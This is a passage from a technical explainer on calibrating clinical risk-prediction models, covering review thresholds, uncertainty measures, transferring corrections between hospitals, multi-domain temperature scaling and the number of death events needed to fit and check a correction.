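If each review takes five minutes, reviewing 20,000 patients instead of 10,000 takes clinicians about 830 more hours and includes 97 more patients who would otherwise die. To save them, clinicians would still have to recognize the danger and have a treatment that works.

Calibration affects how many patients the hospital reviews when it uses a fixed threshold, such as a predicted risk above 1.3%. Logits that are too large in magnitude push many patients below the threshold, so the hospital reviews fewer than it intended. Recalibration restores the intended number but doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so a patient it confidently ranks among the safest will still be among the last to get a review.

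Other measures of uncertainty can require a lot of clinician review or be unreliable. In Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues' study, clinicians would have had to review about three quarters of all patients at the original death rate if they checked everyone whose conformal prediction set contained both outcomes. Chen, Li and colleagues measured disagreement among repeated answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85 for high potassium but only 0.40, worse than chance, for high levels of cholesterol and other blood fats.

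### Using a correction at another hospital

A correction fitted at one hospital works at another only if the same logit corresponds to the same risk there. Suppose patients at a second hospital have less access to follow-up care, which doubles their odds of death but does not appear in their notes. The model gives them the same logits as similar patients at the first hospital, so the corrected risks are about half what they should be. Adding ln(2), or 0.69, to every logit would fix this. Differences in how clinicians write notes can also change the slope, and then changing the intercept is not enough.

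A correction that works in one city can create false reassurance in another. The appendicitis system described earlier overestimated the odds almost 20-fold in Regensburg but was about right on average in Düsseldorf. Subtracting 2.94 from every logit would correct the average in Regensburg. In Düsseldorf, it would divide the predicted odds by about 19, and the system would greatly underestimate children's risk of appendicitis.

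Pooling data from several sites does not by itself fix calibration at new sites. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, tested this on microscope images of cells from separate laboratory experiments. For one network, a single temperature fitted to images from four experiments reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) on those experiments from 26.2% to 9.8%. On 14 new experiments, the same temperature gave an ECE of 13.8%.

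Yu and colleagues then fitted a separate temperature for each of the four experiments and trained a linear regression to predict the right temperature from the network's summary of an image. This lowered ECE to 2.9% on the known experiments and 5.3% on the new ones. A similar method for hospital notes would need outcomes from several hospitals, and it would work best if the new hospital resembled at least one of them. Because the temperature varies from case to case, the method could also change the ranking of patients by predicted risk.

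### How many events a correction needs

For a rare outcome, precision depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of patients. The standard error of the calibration intercept is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of deaths. The table gives approximate 95% margins for a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.85, again assuming bell-shaped logits:

| Deaths in the sample | Discharges needed at a 0.88% death rate | Margin for the predicted odds | Margin for the slope |
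|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | factor of 1.9 | ±0.42 |
| 25 | 2,800 | factor of 1.5 | ±0.27 |
| 100 | 11,400 | factor of 1.2 | ±0.13 |
| 400 | 45,500 | factor of 1.1 | ±0.07 |

With ten deaths, a hospital could detect the large shift caused by balanced class weights, but it could not reliably tell a slope of 0.7 from 1. The standard error of the Platt slope is about 0.21, three times that of a temperature fitted to similar data, because Platt scaling also estimates an intercept.

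*Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* (2026) had only 13 deaths in its test set. Its random forest detected 11 of them, or 85%, but the 95% interval is about 58% to 96%. The calibration intercepts, between −1.00 and −1.91 after correction for class imbalance, were large enough to show that the models overestimated risk, but too imprecise to show how much the models differed from one another.

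Isotonic regression needs more events than Platt scaling because it estimates many levels of risk instead of two numbers. In *Probability calibration-based prediction of recurrence rate* (2021), a study of lymphoma, isotonic regression lowered the average calibration error of three models but increased their largest error in any one bin. The researchers suspected that too few patients had relapsed, which led to overfitting among patients with high predicted risks. If a held-out sample contains no events at all, Platt scaling pushes every risk toward zero. Goto had a similar problem with products that nobody in the calibration data had bought, and solved it by using each product's average purchase rate instead.

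The hospital also needs to fit the correction on one group of patients and check it on another. If it evenly splits 5,000 discharges with 44 deaths, each group has 22 deaths, which is only enough to check the predicted odds to within a factor of about 1.5.

Checking for false reassurance takes much more data, because most deaths occur outside the group with low predicted risks. To measure the death rate in that group to within about 20%, a hospital needs records of around 100 deaths in it. In the example of 100,000 discharges, the low-risk group's death rate was 0.22%, so this would take about 45,000 low-risk patients, or 50,000 discharges in all. A hospital with 5,000 discharges a year would have to wait ten years or pool its data with other hospitals, whose patients may need a different correction.
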